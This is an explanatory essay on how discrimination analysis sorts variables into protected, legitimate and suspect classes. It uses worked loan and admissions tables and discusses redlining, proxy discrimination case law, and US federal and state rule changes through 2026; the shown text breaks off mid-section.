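# Legitimate and suspect covariates in discrimination analysis: how the line is drawn and where it breaks down

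## Protected, legitimate and suspect variables

Discrimination analysis studies whether decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or bail, wrong the members of a particular race, sex, religion or similar group. Statisticians, lawyers, economists and computer scientists all practise it, starting from recorded facts about each person, such as schooling, past debts, age and address. Each of these facts is called a covariate, or variable. Judging whether a decision discriminates requires first deciding which covariates may count towards it.

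A decision rule turns covariates into a decision. In *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) describe the two steps such a rule usually takes. It first computes a risk score, which ideally equals the share of people with the same covariates who go on to have the outcome in question, such as defaulting on a loan. It then applies a threshold, and the bank refuses everyone who scores above it. The best threshold is one half if refusing a good borrower costs as much as accepting a bad one, and shifts if one error costs more. A decision rule doesn't require machine learning. A doctor who treats everyone with a body mass index (weight divided by height squared) above 30 as at risk of diabetes is also using one.

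Anyone who builds a decision rule must choose which covariates to let into the score, and anyone who tests past decisions for discrimination must choose which covariates to hold constant (the controls) when comparing two groups. Someone who compares only applicants with the same credit history accepts that credit history may justify different treatment. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) discusses a criterion that makes this assumption explicit. Under conditional statistical parity, decisions must be independent of race or sex among people with the same values of the "legitimate" covariates. The criterion becomes superficial if the list of legitimate covariates grows too long. If it includes home address and the name of the high school, a large disparity can disappear from the comparison even though no decision has changed.

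The tasks are still separate, because a bank can build a fair or an unfair rule whether its lending record is good or bad.

### Three classes

*Impartial Predictive Modeling* (Johnson, Foster and Stine, 2016) divides variables into protected attributes, legitimate covariates and suspect covariates. In its example, a bank wants to estimate the risk of lending to an applicant. The applicant's race and gender are protected attributes. Education and credit history are legitimate covariates, which the bank may use. The home address is a suspect covariate because it is not legally protected, but a bank can use it to discriminate.

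Race is protected on the assumption that it is not, "or ought not be", a relevant source of merit. The "ought not" matters more, because race and sex often do help to predict repayment or success in a job. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) stresses that the law restricts their use whether or not that use is rational, so a variable remains protected even if it predicts well.

A covariate can be legitimate even if its average differs between groups. Johnson and colleagues require only that the difference have a benign origin, meaning one other than social constraints. Their example is a community that impresses the value of education on its children more than another does. This example is hard to classify because a family's view of schooling may depend on how much its members have benefited from schooling in the past. Johnson and colleagues leave the classification of covariates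 to causal inference, social science and ethics, and take it as given in their mathematics.

The classes also do not describe how much information a variable contains. Calling a variable "legitimate" means that its use is permitted, but it can still be informative about race or sex. Barocas and colleagues warn that features do not split cleanly into "neutral" and "sensitive" ones. When they wrote, visiting the website Pinterest had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such visit reveals little, but a browsing history contains many weak signals of this kind, and together they can identify a person's gender with high accuracy.

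Other authors use "explanatory", "admissible", "resolving" or "socially acceptable" for roughly the same variables as "legitimate", and "contentious" for variables whose legitimacy is disputed. "Suspect" is the term most likely to mislead, because in US constitutional law it applies to race itself, which statisticians call a protected variable.

### Two grounds for suspicion

Johnson and colleagues give two reasons for calling a variable suspect, and they tend to run them together.

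One reason to treat a variable as suspect is social restriction. Suppose that universities long refused applicants from one group. That group will now have less education on average because of those refusals. The extreme case is a rigid caste system in which only the upper caste has the time and money to train its children. Even if anyone may apply for a post and the best candidate gets it, only members of the upper caste have a chance to become the best. By this reasoning, whether a variable is legitimate or suspect depends on where the data come from. Johnson and colleagues describe Finnish schools as giving children much the same access to education wherever they grow up, while American schools differ widely in quality. Education might then count as legitimate in Finnish data and suspect in American data.

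The other reason a variable can be suspect is that it has no bearing of its own on the outcome. A borrower's address, for example, does not itself affect whether they repay a loan. It helps to predict repayment because it is correlated with facts that do matter, such as education, and once the bank has recorded those facts, the address should add nothing to the prediction. Johnson and colleagues would let the bank use location as a stand-in for missing information on education, but not as a stand-in for race. They grant that the two uses are hard to separate precisely.

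A variable can be suspect because it merely stands in for a protected attribute, or because social restrictions shaped who could have it. An address in a segregated American city is suspect on both grounds, which is perhaps why they are easy to confuse. A degree from an unequal school system is suspect only on the second. However unfair the admissions were, the graduate may well earn more and repay loans more reliably, so the degree is relevant to lending in its own right.

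A hypothetical case that Hellman takes from the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz shows the reverse. In it, the law forbids life insurers to use genetic information, so an insurer's algorithm instead uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Joining the group doesn't shorten anyone's life, and membership predicts insurance claims only because members tend to have the genetic predisposition. But injustice does not explain the link, since people who share an illness would seek each other's company even in a perfectly just society.

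Better data can solve the problem of stand-ins, because a bank that records education, income and wealth has much less use for the address. But the problem of social restriction would remain, since even flawless records of people's schooling reflect who had access to it.

This is one reason scholars disagree about what a proxy is. Prince and Schwarcz count a variable as a proxy when it predicts the outcome only through its correlation with the protected attribute. That definition fits the support group but not the zip code, which also correlates with wealth and income and so would help predict repayment even among borrowers of the same race. Under a rival definition, which requires that a history of discrimination or injustice explain the correlation, only the zip code is a proxy. Hellman concludes that choosing between such definitions requires first saying what discrimination is and why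 the law protects certain attributes. That seems right, and it means any purely statistical test for proxies rests on a prior moral or legal choice.

A bank might reply that it did not run the schools. Johnson and colleagues anticipate the argument that many covariates arise outside a private lender's operations and that the lender may not be able to change them. This is a fair point about who should bear the cost of putting things right, but it does not show that education is free of past discrimination.

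### A rule without race in it

In law, disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. American courts associate it with intent, and its rough counterpart in European law is direct discrimination.

Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens one protected group more than others without sufficient justification, whatever its author intended. Indirect discrimination is the rough European counterpart.

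Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reported that a federal rule ending disparate impact liability under the main American credit discrimination statute took effect on 21 July 2026, though lawsuits against the rule continue.

Redlining is the standard example of a rule that doesn't need to use race. Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* defines it as denying people credit because of where they live, even if they personally qualify. The name comes from maps that a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, drew for more than 200 cities in the later 1930s. According to Nelson (2020), in *Mapping Inequality*, the agency graded each neighbourhood from A to D and coloured it green, blue, yellow or red to match. It called the red areas "hazardous" and advised lenders to refuse loans there or to lend only conservatively. A loan officer could follow that advice using the applicant's address and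 the map, without asking about race.

A variable can burden a group heavily even if it is a poor guide to who belongs to that group. In *The HOLC Maps*, Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2023) matched the maps to census records for nine of the ten largest American cities. More than 95 per cent of Black homeowners lived in red zones, but 92 per cent of the homeowners in those zones were white. A rule excluding applicants with red-zone addresses would therefore have shut out nearly every Black homeowner, even though such an address was a poor indicator that an applicant was Black.

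The map-makers did consider race, and their survey forms asked about the "infiltration" of Black and foreign-born families. But Fishback and colleagues estimate that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20 per cent of the concentration of Black households in the red zones. Most of those households lived deep inside districts with low incomes and falling house prices, where decades of discrimination in work, schooling and housing had left them few alternatives. An unprejudiced map-maker who graded only lending risk would have coloured most of the same streets red. This is an example of social restriction, and removing racial language from the forms would have done little to change it.

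The maps illustrate a type of rule better than they document actual lending. The agency had made about 90 per cent of its loans before the mapping began, and the Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) finds it very unlikely that the maps guided the agency's lending or the Federal Housing Administration's mortgage insurance. The Administration redlined openly by its own method, and in its 1938 manual it warned of "inharmonious racial groups".

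That history also explains a disagreement over how to classify redlining. Johnson and colleagues call it the canonical case of disparate impact, but under the Federal Reserve's definition, quoted in Federal Reserve History, it is a form of disparate treatment. The Federal Reserve means a lender who avoids an area because of its residents' race. A lender who avoids the same area because of its house prices raises the question of disparate impact. Both lenders use the same variable, so the doctrine that applies depends on why they use it.

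### What happens when the bank drops the group

Deleting the protected attribute from the data is an obvious way to avoid disparate treatment, but it does not remove the attribute's influence. Johnson and colleagues show why with an invented table of 1,000 borrowers. The table has one permitted variable, education, which is either low or high, and two groups, s+ and s−. The s+ group has more education on average.

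| Education | Group | Defaulted | Did not default | Default rate | Prediction with group dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | s− | 225 | 225 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| Low | s+ | 60 | 90 | 0.40 | 0.475 |
| High | s− | 20 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| High | s+ | 30 | 270 | 0.10 | 0.125 |

The pattern is deliberately simple. In both groups, the default rate is 0.30 higher for borrowers with low education than for those with high education. At both education levels, the rate is 0.10 higher for s− than for s+. A model that contains both education and group reproduces all four rates exactly.

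Suppose the bank then deletes the group column. It can predict only from education, so its best estimate for anyone with low education is the default rate among all 600 such borrowers, 285/600 or 0.475. For the 400 with high education it is 50/400, or 0.125. The gap in predicted default rates between the two education levels has grown from 0.30 to 0.35, although the borrowers are the same.

The extra 0.05 comes from the deleted column. Members of s− make up 75 per cent of the borrowers with low education and 25 per cent of those with high education, a difference of 0.50. Each level of education therefore absorbs a different share of the 0.10 that goes with belonging to s−:

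0.30 + (0.10 × 0.50) = 0.35

The proxy effect is the change in a permitted variable's weight when the model omits the protected attribute and the variable takes over part of that attribute's predictive role. Education, for example, still predicts the outcome in its own right, but its weight now also reflects its correlation with the protected attribute.

Whom the deletion hurts depends on the baseline. Compared with the full model, it helps every member of s−, lowering the prediction from 0.50 to 0.475 for those with low education and from 0.20 to 0.125 for those with high education. Borrowers in s+ with low education lose most. Their prediction rises from 0.40 to 0.475 because they have the same education as many members of s−. Johnson and colleagues use a different baseline for their complaint, in which education keeps its own weight of 0.30 and group membership has no influence. Compared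 with that baseline, the wider gap mainly hurts members of s−, who make up three quarters of the people with low education.

*Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) reaches the same result for regression models in general. Leaving out the protected attribute is harmless only if the attribute has no effect of its own in the data or is unrelated to the permitted variables. In the loan table, either condition would make one of the two factors in the product zero. Real data seldom meet either condition, and the paper argues that deleting the attribute is likely to amplify discrimination. The loan table only partly supports this. Deletion raises the weight on education, but it narrows the gap between the two groups' average predictions from about 0.25 to 0.17, which is still more than the roughly 0.15 that a corrected estimate would leave.

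All of this assumes that education is a legitimate variable. If unequal schools caused the difference in education between the groups, the original 0.30 is also open to objection, and it is a larger problem than the extra 0.05.

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, considers an auditor who fits a model without the protected attribute and then adds it. If the model then relies less on another variable, that variable was acting as a proxy. In the loan table, the weight on education falls from 0.35 to 0.30 when group membership is added, so education counts as a proxy. But Tschantz notes that the answer can depend on which variable the auditor starts with. If the auditor leaves out education instead, the gap between the groups rises from 0.10 to about 0.25, since 245 of the 550 borrowers in s− defaulted against 90 of the 450 in s+. By the same reasoning, group membership is a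 proxy for education, and a stronger one than education is for group membership.

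## How laws, courts and regulators classify variables

Correlation alone cannot show which variable is a proxy for which, so judges and regulators also consider why someone chose a variable, how closely it matches a protected attribute, and whether the decision needed it. The weight given to each question varies by law, so using a diploma or a zip code can be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another.

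### Business necessity

The US Supreme Court set out the effects test in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a power station in North Carolina. Duke Power had long confined its Black employees to the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other operating departments. Since 1955 it had required a high-school diploma for the better departments. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act made job discrimination unlawful, the company began requiring new recruits to those departments to pass two aptitude tests as well. It later let existing staff without a diploma transfer if they passed one test of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension.

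Duke Power's high school and test requirements disqualified Black workers at a higher rate than white workers. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12 per cent of Black men. In another case, 58 per cent of white candidates had passed a set of tests that included Duke Power's two, against 6 per cent of Black candidates.

The lower courts found no intent to discriminate at Duke Power, and the Supreme Court left that finding in place. It still ruled against the company, because nobody there had checked whether the diploma rule or the tests were related to the work. White employees hired before the diploma rule were doing the same jobs well without a diploma.

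The diploma requirement was unlawful only for those jobs, and only because the employer had not justified it. An employer with evidence that graduates did better work could have kept it. The Court connected the gap in schooling to North Carolina's segregated schools, the kind of social restriction that makes a variable suspect for Johnson and colleagues. But that history would not have made a diploma requirement unlawful if diplomas predicted performance. The business necessity test is much better at excluding irrelevant variables than relevant ones that reflect past injustice.

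Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) sets out the order of proof. A claimant must first identify a policy and show that it affects two groups at substantially different rates. The employer can answer that the policy is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by showing that another policy would serve the employer as well with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

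Which variables a firm may use depends partly on how strictly a court reads "necessity". Almost any variable that predicts performance will pass if every policy that raises profit counts as necessary, but few will if the firm must need the policy to survive. The commentary on the federal credit rules long leaned towards the permissive reading. In its example, a lender sets a minimum income for an overdraft, and women and minority applicants fall below it more often. The lender could probably keep the minimum if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness.

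### Pension age as sex

Some criteria match a protected attribute so closely that courts treat them as the attribute itself. The leading British case is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). Mr and Mrs James, both 61, went to a council swimming pool. She got in free and he paid 75 pence, because the council gave free entry to people who had reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men.

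The Court of Appeal accepted that the council wanted to help people living on pensions and found no direct discrimination. The House of Lords reversed the decision by three votes to two. The majority asked whether Mr James would have received the same treatment but for his sex, and concluded that he would not, since a woman of 61 could swim free. Lord Bridge considered "pensionable age" only shorthand for 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.

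Pension age is a poor guide to sex across the whole population, since few people of 30 have reached it and everyone of 70 has. It separates men from women only between 60 and 64. But its definition set a different age for each sex, which made it equivalent to sex. British law allows no general justification for direct sex discrimination, so the council's kind motive could not make the rule lawful. The two dissenting judges thought the council's reason should count. Under the majority's approach, courts avoid arguments about motives, and a council that wants to help people with little money can ask about income instead.

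The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection doesn't prohibit a criterion merely because it correlates with sex, however strongly. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a state law that preferred military veterans for public jobs, although about 98 per cent of the veterans were men. The law preferred veterans of either sex, and it also disadvantaged the many men who had never served. The Court held that a legislature violates the Constitution if it adopts a law "because of" its adverse effect on women, but not if it does so merely "in spite of" that effect.

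A variable can also apply only to members of a group without applying to all of them. Fagan's example is a foreign accent. If everyone who has one was born abroad, a rule against foreign accents excludes only immigrants, but it doesn't affect the many immigrants who speak without one. Legislatures sometimes settle such cases. In *Rogers v. American Airlines* (1981), a Black employee argued unsuccessfully that a ban on cornrow hairstyles discriminated by race. California and several other states have since passed laws protecting such hairstyles.

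### An accurate predictor that insurers may not use

Sex helps predict how long people live and how often they crash their cars. A 2004 European Union directive nevertheless required insurers to stop charging men and women different premiums, but let member states allow exemptions where reliable data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium adopted the exemption for life insurance, and the consumer association Test-Achats challenged the Belgian law. In March 2011 the European Court of Justice struck down the directive's exemption, effective 21 December 2012.

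The Court didn't dispute the actuarial evidence. It reasoned that an exemption without an end date worked against the directive's aim of equal premiums. Advocate General Kokott, who advised the Court in the case, had argued more broadly that insurers were using sex as a convenient substitute for habits and living conditions that were harder to record. On that view, sex was a proxy for those factors, as group membership was for education in the loan table.

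Before the ruling, young women in many countries paid less for car insurance because they caused fewer claims. The ruling makes the use of sex unlawful, regardless of how well it predicts or why it is used. Defenders argue that a careful young man should not pay for the crashes of other young men. Critics respond that equal premiums make lower-risk people subsidise higher-risk ones.

In guidelines of December 2011, the European Commission allowed insurers to keep using variables that correlate with sex if they were true risk factors in their own right. Its example was engine size, which affects car insurance claims but also correlates with sex, because men tend to drive more powerful cars. The Commission's distinction doesn't address how much weight such a variable should carry. Once an insurer drops sex from its model, engine size can gain extra weight by acting as a proxy for sex.

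### Neutral criteria chosen for the people they exclude

A criterion with no protected attribute in its definition can still be unlawful if someone picks it because of whom it will affect. The US Supreme Court's best-known illustration, from a 1993 case that Fagan quotes, is that "a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews." Few people other than Jews wear yarmulkes, and there is no other obvious reason to tax them, so a court may presume that the tax was meant to target Jews. The high correlation is evidence of purpose, but *Feeney* shows that it isn't enough when there is a plausible alternative reason.

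Officials rarely admit to a discriminatory purpose. Since *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), American judges have inferred it from circumstances, including how unequal a policy's effects are, the events leading up to it, and whether officials departed from their usual procedures.

European judges have applied similar reasoning to geography. A Bulgarian electricity company, CHEZ, mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, where it said residents tampered with them, and about 1.7 metres up elsewhere. In 2015 the European Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons relating to ethnic origin, and otherwise could be indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it. The case also shows that a rule aimed at a group can wrong people outside it, since the complainant,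 who ran a shop in the district, was not Roma.

The same principle limits attempts to help a group. Fagan imagines a college that notices that East Asian applicants often combine high test scores with many hours of volunteering. The college breaks the law if it marks down that combination to admit fewer of them. He argues that a university that selects for family income or first-generation status to admit more Black students is using the same statistical method. Whether such selection is lawful became the main legal dispute about proxies in education after the Supreme Court ended race-based college admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023). Lower courts have so far allowed some neutral policies. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia high school's policy of reserving places for the best pupils from each middle school, even though it reduced the share of places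 going to Asian American applicants.

A purpose test is appealing because it targets the conduct most people mean by discrimination and leaves honest decision-makers alone. But a careful discriminator leaves little evidence, and a careless employer can do as much damage as a malicious one. The court in *Griggs* did not apply a purpose test, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove why Duke Power required diplomas.

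### American federal law since April 2025

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". A president cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so the order's effect in each field depends on where the liability comes from.

| Law | Field | Source of disparate-impact liability | Position by December 2026 |
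|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employment | The statute itself, since 1991 | Workers can still sue; federal enforcement in retreat |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing and home loans | Supreme Court ruling of 2015 | Claims survive; housing department has proposed deleting its own rules |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All credit | Federal regulation, since 1977 | Regulation changed from 21 July 2026; under challenge in court |
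| Title VI | Bodies that receive federal money | Agency regulations | Removed by several departments |

Title VI was the easiest to change because its effects test existed only in the regulations of each funding department. The statute itself forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The Department of Justice (2025) removed the test from its regulations on 10 December 2025, followed by the Department of Commerce (2026) in April and the Department of Transportation (2026) in June. In July the health department, HHS (2026), announced a similar rule, and the Education Department's took effect, according to the New Jersey School Boards Association's *U.S. Department of Education Rescinds Title VI Regulations* (2026). The Labor Department also acted that month, and HR Dive (2026) noted in its report on the rule that individuals cannot themselves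 sue over disparate impact under Title VI. Private claimants therefore cannot take over enforcement where a department has dropped the test.

For credit, the change rested on a reading of the statute. In Texas Department of Housing v. *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under antidiscrimination laws whose wording refers to the consequences of actions and not just to the actor's state of mind. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other attributes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation under that Act, found no wording about consequences in it. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) gives this reasoning and also raises a practical concern that lenders afraid of liability for unequal results might take race into account to avoid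 such results.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Opponents argued that the statute's text supports effects claims, that regulators had read it that way for five decades, and that lenders' growing use of complex models makes the test more useful. Their best evidence is the Senate committee report on the 1976 amendments, which said courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices and named *Griggs* as a guide. The Bureau replied that a statute's words outweigh its legislative history. Courts may still reject the Bureau's view, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the statute allows effects claims, and since 2024 judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reported that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts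 association of community developers sued on 29 October 2026 to overturn the rule.

The housing department has been more cautious. In January, HUD (2026) proposed deleting its rules on discriminatory effects and leaving the matter to the courts. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026), it did not argue that disparate-impact claims are invalid. That position would have been hard to defend after *Inclusive Communities*. Mortgage lenders therefore remain exposed to the effects test under the Fair Housing Act, even though the credit regulation no longer contains it.

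The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in June that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's interpretation of Title VII is unconstitutional. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the Commission, which requested it, and does not change the statute or any court ruling. An employer that brings back a diploma requirement like Duke Power's can still lose a lawsuit brought by a private claimant.

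### Policing proxies without disparate impact

Even after these changes, a lender may not copy the red areas of an old map because Black families live there. Using an address for that reason is disparate treatment, which remains unlawful. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that, under the regulation's new official comment, neutral criteria are still unlawful when they are proxies that a creditor designs or applies with discriminatory intent.

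The Justice Department had applied the same theory to a different target in July 2025. In guidance for recipients of federal money, Attorney General Pam Bondi described as "unlawful proxies" neutral criteria that an organisation selects because they correlate with race or sex, or uses to intentionally favour or disfavour a group. Her examples included recruiting in particular areas or institutions mainly because of their racial make-up, and asking applicants about "lived experience" or "cultural competence" in order to learn or reward their race. A government can thus drop the effects test while becoming stricter about proxies, because the proxy theory depends on the organisation's purpose and doesn't require a finding that a policy's results were unjustified.

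Under the guidance, a lender who avoids a district because of who lives there and a university that recruits there for the same reason are legally doing the same kind of thing. Supporters say equal treatment requires this consistency. Critics can answer that fighting exclusion is a different purpose from practising it, and that no court has treated every effort to widen a pool of applicants as racial discrimination. The guidance is the Department's view of the law, and the Virginia ruling suggests that judges may require more than awareness of who will benefit to find discrimination.

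Effects can still serve as evidence in a legal system based on intent. Manatt's *DOJ* quotes a passage in which the Office of Legal Counsel treats disparate impact as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. A large gap in results can raise a suspicion of intent, which a good explanation can remove. The Office rejects liability where no inference of intent arises.

A purpose test leaves a gap when a computer chooses the variables. Fagan describes a study of about 250,000 purchases on a German shopping website, in which 2.14 per cent of customers on mobile phones defaulted, against 0.74 per cent of those on desktop computers. If an American lender's software found the same pattern, the device might well correlate with race through income, but nobody would have chosen it for that reason. The lender would therefore pass a purpose test. Under an effects test it would have to defend the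 variable, and would lose if a less discriminatory one worked as well.

Fagan partly connects the theories. Suppose a bank learns that a variable closely matches race and that its other variables make this one redundant. If the bank keeps it anyway, race is the most likely explanation, and Fagan would treat the knowing use of a redundant proxy as intentional discrimination. The argument is sound but applies to few cases, because banks have little reason to keep a variable that adds nothing, and most disputed variables add something.

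### State rules that name proxies

Several states have moved in the other direction and addressed proxies in their own laws. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect from 1 January 2026, bars employers from using artificial intelligence in hiring, promotion and similar decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes "as a proxy" for protected classes. The statute is unusual in naming a specific variable, but it doesn't ban every use of zip codes. An employer that needs staff to live near a hospital could argue that it is using zip codes to measure distance, though it would still be responsible for any discriminatory effect.

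California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, instead define a proxy as any characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected one, regardless of the employer's intent. Using a proxy isn't unlawful in itself. The employer is liable if the automated system or selection criterion discriminates and no defence applies, and evidence that the employer tested for bias beforehand can help its case. Many ordinary facts about people correlate with age, sex or race, so the definition is easy to meet, and liability depends mainly on whether the system or criterion discriminates and whether a defence applies.

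Colorado's 2021 insurance law covers insurers' use of external consumer data, such as credit scores, shopping habits or social media activity, and models built on them. An insurer discriminates unfairly if the data correlate with a protected attribute, their use leads to disproportionately negative outcomes for the group, and those outcomes exceed the "reasonable correlation" to the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs. An insurer may therefore use a variable that disadvantages a group to the extent that the group's actual claims support the difference. This is more lenient than *Test-Achats*, where accurate data were no defence. The law also leaves regulators to decide how much correlation is reasonable.

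New York's Department of Financial Services set out a procedure for insurers in a 2024 circular letter about similar data and artificial intelligence. An insurer should check whether its underwriting or pricing has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected class. If it does, the insurer should look for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and then search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would meet its business needs. These steps are roughly the stages of a *Griggs* case, but the insurer carries them out itself before any lawsuit.

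New Jersey has gone furthest in lending. In December 2025 its civil rights division adopted a general disparate-impact rule that covers jobs, housing and home loans. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that state officials have named credit history, criminal history and minimum income requirements among the practices the rule covers. A New Jersey lender may have to defend its use of credit history, which Johnson and colleagues list as a legitimate covariate.

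The Mortgage Bankers Association sued in September 2026. It argues that a claimant can rely on census or national figures without showing that a lender's own applicants fared differently, and that in housing and lending the business must prove that no less discriminatory method existed. The association says lenders can protect themselves from such claims only by making race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. This is the most serious practical objection to effects tests, and it applies most strongly where the claimant has little to prove. It is weaker against a rule like Title VII's, which requires the claimant to propose a workable alternative. An employer can replace an irrelevant diploma requirement with a better test of the work without considering anyone's race.

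Not every state has moved this way. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids AI systems built with the intent to discriminate, and provides that a disparate impact alone is not enough to show that intent. But in September 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reported that fourteen state attorneys general had issued guidance promising to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in lending, housing, employment and other fields. A national lender's model may therefore be subject to an effects test in some states and only a purpose test in others.

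### Fagan's caps on proxy power

Fagan proposes a way to quantify terms such as "closely correlated" and "reasonable correlation". His measure, proxy power, is the share of the variation in an outcome that a protected attribute explains indirectly, through the variables in a model. He suggests three rules that differ in strictness.

The bluntest rule is a ban on perfect or nearly perfect substitutes for a protected trait. Fagan imagines a college where some applicants come from segregated high schools, so that the school's name reveals the race of 20 per cent of applicants. The college should drop the school's name if grades and test scores can predict success without it.

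He would have courts compare models in the far more common case of partial substitutes. If two lending models predict repayment equally well, but the proxy power for race is 8 per cent in one and 5 per cent in the other, the lender should use the second. In another of his examples, an employer fills 100 posts and expects $20 million in added profit whether or not its model includes the applicants' undergraduate major. The model picks 60 men and 40 women if it includes the major, and 50 of each if it doesn't. Since the expected profit is the same either way, the employer can hardly claim that the variable is necessary.

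Real comparisons are seldom so neat, because different ways of measuring proxy power can give different answers. Fagan therefore suggests that courts and lawmakers could develop a cap over time. With a cap of 5 per cent, his illustration, courts would prefer a model at 4 per cent to one at 6 per cent but ignore differences between two models below the cap. A lender would know when it could stop searching for alternatives, and courts would avoid costly disputes over small statistical differences. A cap could also remove variables that add a little profit but create a large disparity. It suits stable fields such as lending better than fast-changing ones, and it requires a measurable goal such as repayment, so it would not work for "training future leaders", one of Harvard's stated aims.

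A more basic problem with the proposal is how Fagan would measure proxy power. He would calculate R-squared, the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for, first without race and then with it, and treat the increase as the model's proxy power. But the increase measures what race adds beyond the other variables, so it shrinks as those variables become better proxies for race.

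In the loan table, education alone accounts for about 13.2 per cent of the variation in default, and adding the group raises this to about 14.0 per cent. The bank's proxy power by Fagan's measure is therefore 0.8 per cent. If the bank replaced education with a code that exactly matches group membership, adding the group would change nothing, and the proxy power would be zero. A bank that sorts borrowers entirely by group therefore scores better than one that uses their education, and both are well under the cap.

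Fagan mentions another method, which scores each variable by multiplying its correlation with the protected attribute by its importance to the prediction. He warns that this can be inaccurate, but it would give the copied code a high score. A workable cap would need a method closer to this one. It would also need data on applicants' race, which federal rules generally bar lenders from requesting except in mortgage lending.

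Even a well-measured cap would treat every source of correlation alike. Education and home address would count toward the same limit, although education may affect repayment directly and address may only stand in for something else. Where schools are very unequal, a bank that used only education and credit history might exceed the limit, while a bank in a more equal country could use addresses freely and stay below it.

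## What regression theory says about each class

Statisticians who want to treat education and home address differently have written a separate rule for each class of variable. Under the simplest rule, they compare only people who are alike on the legitimate variables.

### Comparing like with like

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, call a variable "explanatory" if it is related to the protected attribute but also carries objective information about the outcome. Conditional parity requires equal acceptance rates for men and women with the same explanatory values. The paper applies this condition to an invented university with 1,000 female and 1,000 male applicants.

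| Programme | Women applying | Women accepted | Men applying | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 800 | 15% | 200 | 25% |
| Computer science | 200 | 35% | 800 | 45% |

Overall, the university accepts 19 per cent of the women and 41 per cent of the men. If the choice of programme doesn't count as an explanation, the whole gap of 22 points is discrimination. If it does count, the analyst has to estimate how many men and women would have got in if each programme had accepted both at the same rate. For that rate, Žliobaitė and colleagues take the midpoint of the male and female rates, which is 20 per cent for medicine and 40 per cent for computer science. At those rates 24 per cent of the women and 36 per cent of the men would get in, because a larger share of the women apply to medicine. The choice of programme therefore explains 12 points of the gap, and the other 10 are discrimination.

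An analyst who used the actual acceptance rates (17 per cent for medicine and 43 per cent for computer science) instead of the midpoints would count 15.6 points as explained and only 6.4 points as discrimination. But medicine's rate is low partly because most of its applicants are women and the university marks women down, so using that rate would count some of the bias against women as an effect of applying to medicine.

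Suppose the analyst also controls for the applicant's secondary school, and every applicant went to a single-sex school. Each comparison group then contains only men or only women, so the analyst cannot compare men with women and finds no discrimination.

Long lists of ordinary variables have the same effect. For 2,000 applicants, ten yes-or-no facts define 1,024 possible groups, and twenty define more than a million. Žliobaitė and colleagues suggest clustering similar people into larger groups, and in their test they first removed variables very closely tied to sex, such as marital status and occupation. Someone still has to decide which ties are too close. In their American census data, race explained none of the income gap between men and women. The variable "relationship" explained much of it, but its values include "husband" and "wife", which reveal a person's sex. They conclude that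 there is in general no objective truth about which variable is the better explanation, and that the law or experts in the field must choose.

*The Correlated Proxy Problem* (2025) similarly criticizes research on selection, where "kitchen-sink" lists of controls can hide what the selection process itself adds to inequality. Even when an attribute is a legitimate control, analysts often cannot observe it and have only another variable that represents it (Binkyte-Sadauskiene, Gorla and Palamidessi, 2024). A university that cares about ability, for example, has only test scores.

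Conditional parity also places no limit on the weight of a permitted variable. In the loan table, a bank that drops the group and predicts from education alone satisfies the rule, since everyone with the same education gets the same estimate. But education's weight rises from 0.30 to 0.35 because it absorbs part of the group's weight.

### An imaginary complete record

Johnson and colleagues begin with what a bank would know if it knew everything relevant about a borrower. Some legitimate facts are on file, such as education. Others are not, such as drug use or the borrower's income over the coming years. Their fairness assumption is that the group would add nothing to the complete record:

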